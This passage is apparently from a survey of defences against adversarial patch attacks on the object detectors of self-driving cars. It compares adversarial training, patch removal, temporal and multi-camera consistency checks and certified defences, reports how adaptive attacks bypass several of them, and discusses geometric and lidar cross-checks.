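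That figure is consistent with the 6.67%, since a system that stores every sign it detects also stores a false one. But the patterns must not look like signs to people, or the attacker has simply made a fake sign. In a user study, 68% of participants took the patterns from an earlier image-generator method for real signs. Ma and colleagues therefore added steps to remove readable text and numbers.

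The study's evidence about braking comes from a simulator, where the new patterns caused unnecessary emergency stops in 100% of runs and older attacks caused none. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen helped write this study, both stop-sign simulation studies, and the study that tested four production models, so an independent group has yet to check most of the system-level evidence on sign attacks.

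## Defences that use scale and time

Sign memory in production cars and gap-bridging in trackers blunt some patches without looking for them. Researchers have also built defences aimed at patches, and each kind depends on a different assumption:

- Adversarial training adds patched images to the detector's training data. It helps if the patches on the road have enough in common with those in training.
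- Patch removal finds the patch and paints over it before detection. It helps if the patch looks different from the rest of the scene.
- Consistency checks compare the camera's current picture, or the detector's output for it, with earlier frames or other cameras. They help if the patch makes the two disagree.
- Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object. The proof is worth something if the real patch stays within those limits.

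*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these defences on one YOLO detector. The table gives the time per image as a multiple of the undefended detector's, and the mean average precision on ordinary photographs without patches.

| Defence | Kind | Time | Clean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.0 | 56.2% |
| Training on patched stop signs | training | 1.0 | 53.9% |
| LGS | removal | 1.1 | 47.2% |
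| SAC | removal | 5.6 | 55.8% |
| ObjectSeeker | certified | 96.6 | 55.7% |

LGS smooths areas where colours change sharply, which also damages ordinary texture. SAC runs a second network that outlines the patch. On the in-car computer that Wu and colleagues used, the undefended detector processes 66.9 frames per second. At that rate, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 m in that time.

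### Training on patched images

Each step of adversarial training computes a patch that raises the detector's error, then adjusts the detector to lower its error on the patched image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ξ of L( f_θ(x with ξ) ) ]

θ stands for the detector's weights, ξ for the patch, and L for the detector's ordinary training loss. The extra work all happens before the car leaves the factory.

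In *PBCAT* (ICCV 2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues combine two disturbances in training images. They choose a random spot inside an object's box, divide a square patch there into 64 pieces, and keep the half where a change would affect the loss most. They also add imperceptible noise to the whole image. They reuse gradients from one step to the next, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of normal training.

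The table shows the average precision of Faster R-CNN at finding people. AdvCaT covers whole garments, as AdvTexture does, and resembles camouflage.

| Training | No patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The first two columns report results on INRIA photographs, and the other two on rendered people. PBCAT lowers precision on unpatched photographs by less than one point and roughly doubles it against AdvPatch. This improvement depends on the noise. Training with square patches alone gave 35.4% precision against AdvPatch, slightly worse than standard training, and adding the noise raised this to 72.8%.

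PBCAT sets the side of the patch at a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the object's box, so small, distant people get small patches. On a square box, the default patch covers 16% of the area. Li and colleagues also tried larger ones, with 16 pieces in place of 64:

| Share of a square box | AdvPatch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 78.3% | 50.8% |
| 36% | 80.4% | 49.1% |
| 64% | 63.4% | 24.6% |

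Training on very large patches made the detector worse even against the garment patterns, which are also large. Li and colleagues guess that such patches cover too much of the object for the detector to learn from what is left.

The benefit also varies between detectors. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT raised precision from 2.4% to 56.3% for DN-DETR, a transformer detector, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% for FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. None of these tests used driving footage. The closest was a test on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, in which the trained detector found the wearers in most frames.

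### Finding and removing the patch

The broadest comparison of defences is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from 2025. Its dataset has 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels, made by pasting 94 types of patch onto photographs from INRIA and COCO. The patches come from 13 attacks on 11 detectors, and each was computed with full access to the detector it targeted. The task is pedestrian detection, but not in driving scenes.

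The table gives the average precision for people after each removal defence, first averaged over the tests and then in the defence's worst case.

| Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
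| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three defences, NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD, are practically tied on average. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that do not resemble ordinary image data, NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches, and PAD relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car's camera records 900 frames. NutNet is among the fastest, so it looks like the better candidate for a car.

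NAPGuard outlined the patches most accurately, but NutNet, whose outlines were only average, protected the detector best. Tuning a defence to outline patches more accurately may therefore not improve how well it protects the detector.

In the physical test, the researchers took 540 pictures of 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 m. Without a defence, precision rose with distance from 60% to 85%. LGS and NAPGuard removed the patches successfully. PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it tended to misclassify people as patches and mask them, which on a road would hide pedestrians from the detector, as the attacker intends. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, which is about the angle of a car's camera to a pedestrian facing the car.

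Larger patches were easier to find, but precision after the defence was lower. That makes sense if the patch is on the target, since painting over it leaves part of the object missing. For example, if stickers cover a quarter of a stop sign, that quarter is still missing even after the stickers are perfectly removed.

Most of the defences did little against two kinds of natural-looking patch, such as pictures of dogs, but precision against those patches stayed above 70% even with no defence. A defence's familiarity with the type of patch matters more than whether the patch looks natural. After retraining on the new dataset, SAC's precision against one type of patch missing from that dataset rose from 4% to 71%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18% to 22%. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that NAPGuard flagged only one of 525 real photographs of their own patches.

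### Comparing a frame with earlier ones

All the defences so far treat each picture separately. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, describes ADAV, which uses the fact that a car ahead should still be in roughly the same place half a second later. For every frame, ADAV works through these steps:

1. Run YOLOv5 and compare all its raw outputs, which cover 25,200 candidate boxes, with the stored outputs from half a second earlier. The measure is the mean squared difference.
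2. If the difference is below a threshold, accept the frame and store its outputs for later comparisons.
3. If it is above the threshold, calculate which pixels contributed most to the difference. Add up these contributions in small squares of 20 by 20 pixels.
4. Replace every square whose total is unusually high with a neutral colour, run the detector again, and store the cleaned outputs.

The threshold for "unusually high" is the median total plus a multiple of the interquartile range. If the difference has no single source, as when the light changes, few squares should stand out, and the image should stay mostly unchanged. The small squares also let ADAV cover patches of irregular shape.

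Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean videos from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam recordings, and on copies of them with a patch added digitally. The patch appeared at a random moment between 1 and 10 seconds into the video and then moved between random points. Its size varied smoothly between 0.2 and 2 times the original 200 by 200 pixels. The 200 videos contain 240,000 frames.

| Defence | Precision, patched | Precision, clean | Frames/s, patched | Frames/s, clean |
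|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 46% | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 30% | 38% | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 41% | 8 | 8 |
| Universal Defense Frame | 20% | 43% | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 36% | 44% | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovers 14 of the 24 points that the detector loses to the patch, and hardly slows the detector on clean video. When ADAV has to find and remove a patch, the speed drops to 20 frames per second, which is still usable.

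ADAV's check flagged 95% of frames with a patch above 0.8 times the original size, but only 52% of frames with a smaller one. The published accuracy and precision also imply that it falsely flagged roughly 19% of unpatched frames, though the small loss of precision on those frames suggests that most of these false alarms did little harm.

Mu considers small patches less important because their effect is weaker. For a car's camera, however, the patches in the test are very large. At YOLOv5's input width of 640 pixels, a patch at 0.8 times its original size is 160 pixels wide. With the example camera, a 60 cm poster appears that wide at 1.25 m from the lens. Even the smallest patch in the test, at 40 pixels, is as wide as the same poster at 5 m. The test therefore does not cover such a poster at 20 m.

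The check is also weaker against patches that change few of the 25,200 candidates. Mu's patches change many because they suppress detections across the whole scene, but a sticker that hides only the stop sign beneath it changes a handful. When ADAV misses a patched frame, it stores that frame's outputs as clean, so half a second later it compares one patched frame with another. These misses are most likely at the beginning, when an approaching patch is still small, although the measured detection rates probably include some of this effect already.

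Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, uses time differently, by randomly generating up to ten slightly altered copies of the detector for each frame. The copies differ in small changes to their weights and in how they shuffle pixels within 4-by-4 blocks. A patch computed on the original detector seldom fools all of the copies. In a digital test on stop signs, where a detection by any copy was accepted, the success rate of Wang and colleagues' corrected patch fell from 72.8% to 19.5%. AdROD was trained without patches, so it isn't tied to one type of patch.

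Processing ten copies of each frame reduces the speed to 5.4 frames per second, so the on-demand mode normally runs only the ordinary detector and a tracker. It starts processing copies when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. Objects that the car leaves behind don't trigger this, because they shrink or slide out of view first. Without an attack, this mode takes 3% longer than the detector alone. Under attack it averaged 13.9 frames per second, and in an outdoor test the patch still succeeded in 5.8% of frames. Waiting only one frame cut this to 3.3%, but then almost every momentary miss triggered the extra processing.

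The on-demand mode can't help if the detector never finds the object. Wu and colleagues observed that YOLO detected patched signs steadily from afar and lost them only at closer range. In tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, however, hiding patches worked best from far away, which is the harder case for this mode. Even then, the patch would have to hide the object almost without fail, because a single detection on the approach can start a track and activate the defence.

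### Comparing cameras

When a car has several cameras, their views usually overlap, and a defence can check whether they agree. *AD²*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), does this for three cameras over two consecutive time steps, 0.05 seconds apart. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then relates the left, centre and right views to each other, and another relates the current moment to the previous one. A final layer labels the moment as normal or as one of three known attacks.

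On 4,450 samples from the CARLA simulator, AD² made no errors. CyberDet, an older attack detector, reached 98.1% accuracy on the same samples with about twenty times as many parameters (23.5 million compared with 1.1 million). AD² adds a negligible delay of 0.16 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet. It does not modify the driving network, so it affects the network's accuracy only when it raises a false alarm.

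A perfect score in this test is weaker evidence than it looks. Sahu and colleagues trained and tested the system on the same three attacks, though on different routes. There were no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be about one in 600. At 20 checks per second, that would be two false alarms a minute, and the proposed response to an alarm is to stop the car safely.

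More importantly for patches, none of the three attacks uses a printed pattern. One blurs the image by shaking the camera's stabiliser with sound, one disturbs the camera's circuits with radio waves, and one adds faint changes to the digital image. All three corrupt the image after the light has left the scene. A poster is part of the scene, so two cameras record the same poster from slightly different positions. Their images agree, and comparing them therefore reveals much less. The test did not examine patch size, but a small poster would presumably alter the 64 numbers less than a blur across the whole image.

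### Guarantees for a bounded patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) was the slowest defence in Wu and colleagues' comparison. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. If a line has the whole patch on one side and enough of the object on the other, one of the two masked images shows the object with no adversarial pixels, so no patch pattern can change the detector's output on that image. ObjectSeeker then merges duplicate boxes by a rule that cannot delete all the good ones.

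To certify an object, a tester checks that for every possible patch position, at least one masked image yields a suitable box. The guarantee then holds for any pattern on a patch of that size. The table shows the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image, using the detector YOLOR.

| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
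| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects when there was no attack. Clean precision dropped by about one point. The guarantee is also modest in that a correctly labelled box counts if it overlaps the object at all.

Patches on the object matter most for stop signs, and they get the fewest guarantees. A limit stated as a share of the image is also poorly suited to driving. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is a square with sides of 144 pixels. With the example camera, a stop sign is smaller than that at any distance beyond 5.2 m, so the permitted patch could cover the sign completely and no defence could certify it. A limit stated as a share of the sign would be more useful, but it would still leave little margin. If a square patch in the middle of a square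 sign covers a quarter of it, a mask that removes the patch leaves at most a quarter of the sign visible.

Multiple patches are harder to defend against because the number of masks needed grows exponentially with the number of patches. Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign already had two stickers. In the 2025 comparison, ObjectSeeker reached 69% precision against one patch on YOLOv3, while NutNet reached 87% and the undefended detector 32%. Choosing ObjectSeeker means accepting weaker performance against today's patches to gain certainty about some objects.

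### When the attacker knows the defence

The main objection to defences without a proof is that they are often tested on patches computed without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the optimisation. For example, LGS smooths rough areas, so the attacker can penalise roughness more heavily to get a smooth patch that LGS does not alter.

Li and colleagues tested every defence in their comparison this way. The table gives the average precision for detecting people in the INRIA photographs, with the AdvPatch attack adapted to each defence.

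| Defence | Precision under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| None | 37.3% |
| LGS | 24.1% |
| NAPGuard | 47.0% |
| SAC | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 64.4% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% |

The detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. Against adaptive versions of the two garment patterns, every defence that didn't use adversarial training scored 6% or less. The paper describes SAC as the best of these defences against AdvPatch, but Jedi scored higher in the paper's own results. PBCAT has no separate component to bypass, so the ordinary attack on the trained network is already adaptive.

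*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also found that adaptive attacks can bypass many defences. SAC was among the easiest to bypass, and PAD was the most resistant. Jedi and Zmask remained fairly effective because they detect properties that a strong patch seems to need, such as very dense detail or unusually strong activity inside the network. A patch that avoids those properties loses much of its effect.

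The evidence for PAD's resistance is weaker. The paper attributes this resistance to the complexity of the segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. An attacker can sometimes get around this by computing the patch on a simpler substitute for the defence, so a failed attack may only mean that the testers did not find one that works. The two studies also report different results for SAC, which still added 20 points in Li and colleagues' test. This is most likely because the adaptive attacks differed in strength.

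Consistency checks are also vulnerable to attacks designed to evade them. PercepGuard feeds an object's boxes from the last ten frames into a small network that checks whether the object moves like its label. A "pedestrian" that moves like a car raises an alarm. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 BDD100K sequences in which an attack made the detector label cars as pedestrians. It scored 0.78 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. *FlyTrap* (2025) then attacked camera systems that follow a chosen target, using a pattern optimised to keep the boxes' movement plausible. PercepGuard had detected 99% of attacks in its original evaluation, but it detected only 2.8% of these, which is below its normal false-alarm rate of about 5%.

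Mu reports no adaptive attack on ADAV, and argues only that patches which change over time would still have to pass the consistency check. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know about AD², and point out that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or radio signals. This is a fair reply for their attacks, but it does not rule out an adaptive attack that uses a printed patch. Wu and colleagues design AdROD for an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers drawn for each frame. That is a sounder assumption, because the car can keep those numbers secret even if its software leaks.

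### When every frame is wrong

A temporal check detects changes between frames, so it can miss a patch that hides an object in every frame. Huang and colleagues tested this on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines several cameras and carries information from frame to frame. The detector filtered out patches whose effect varied between frames. Their own patch suppressed the pedestrian consistently, so the detector never created an internal record of that person to carry forward. Fernandez and colleagues similarly conclude that, in vision-language driving models, requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop attacks that last six to eight frames.

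This defeats checks that compare the detector only with its own recent output. Motion and size give a check something else to compare with. If the car knows its speed v, and a box of height s grows at a rate of r pixels per second, then the distance and the real height of a stationary object are

Z = v·s / r and H = s·Z / f

When a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 m from a stop sign, the sign's box is 37.5 pixels high and grows by 26 pixels per second. From these measurements and the car's speed, the software can calculate the distance of 20 m and a sign height of 0.75 m. If the detector mistakes the middle of a poster for a stop sign, the calculated height might be 0.2 m, and the software could reject the detection however consistently it is reported. Once the detector has found a real sign, the software can use the same geometry to calculate where the sign must appear later. But this can't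 reveal an object that the detector has never reported, because there is no box to measure.

For those objects the disagreement has to come from another sensor. Lidar measures the shape of objects in the road, and a pattern on a pedestrian's coat does not change that shape. Lidar helps less with a stop sign, because the car needs to know what the sign means, although a stored map could supply that. Lidar detections can also be checked over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicted where objects should move and compared the prediction with lidar detections. It detected fake cars with a 98% success rate, running 41 checks per second.

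Such checks need some tolerance, because sensors never agree exactly even when they aren't under attack, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attack shifted boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) did something similar with a fixed camouflage pattern. As the viewing angle changed, the detected vehicle's box drifted smoothly, as if the vehicle were moving, and the approaching car braked unnecessarily. According to the paper, sensor fusion and physical checks should reduce this weakness but not remove it, partly because attackers can deceive the other sensors as well.
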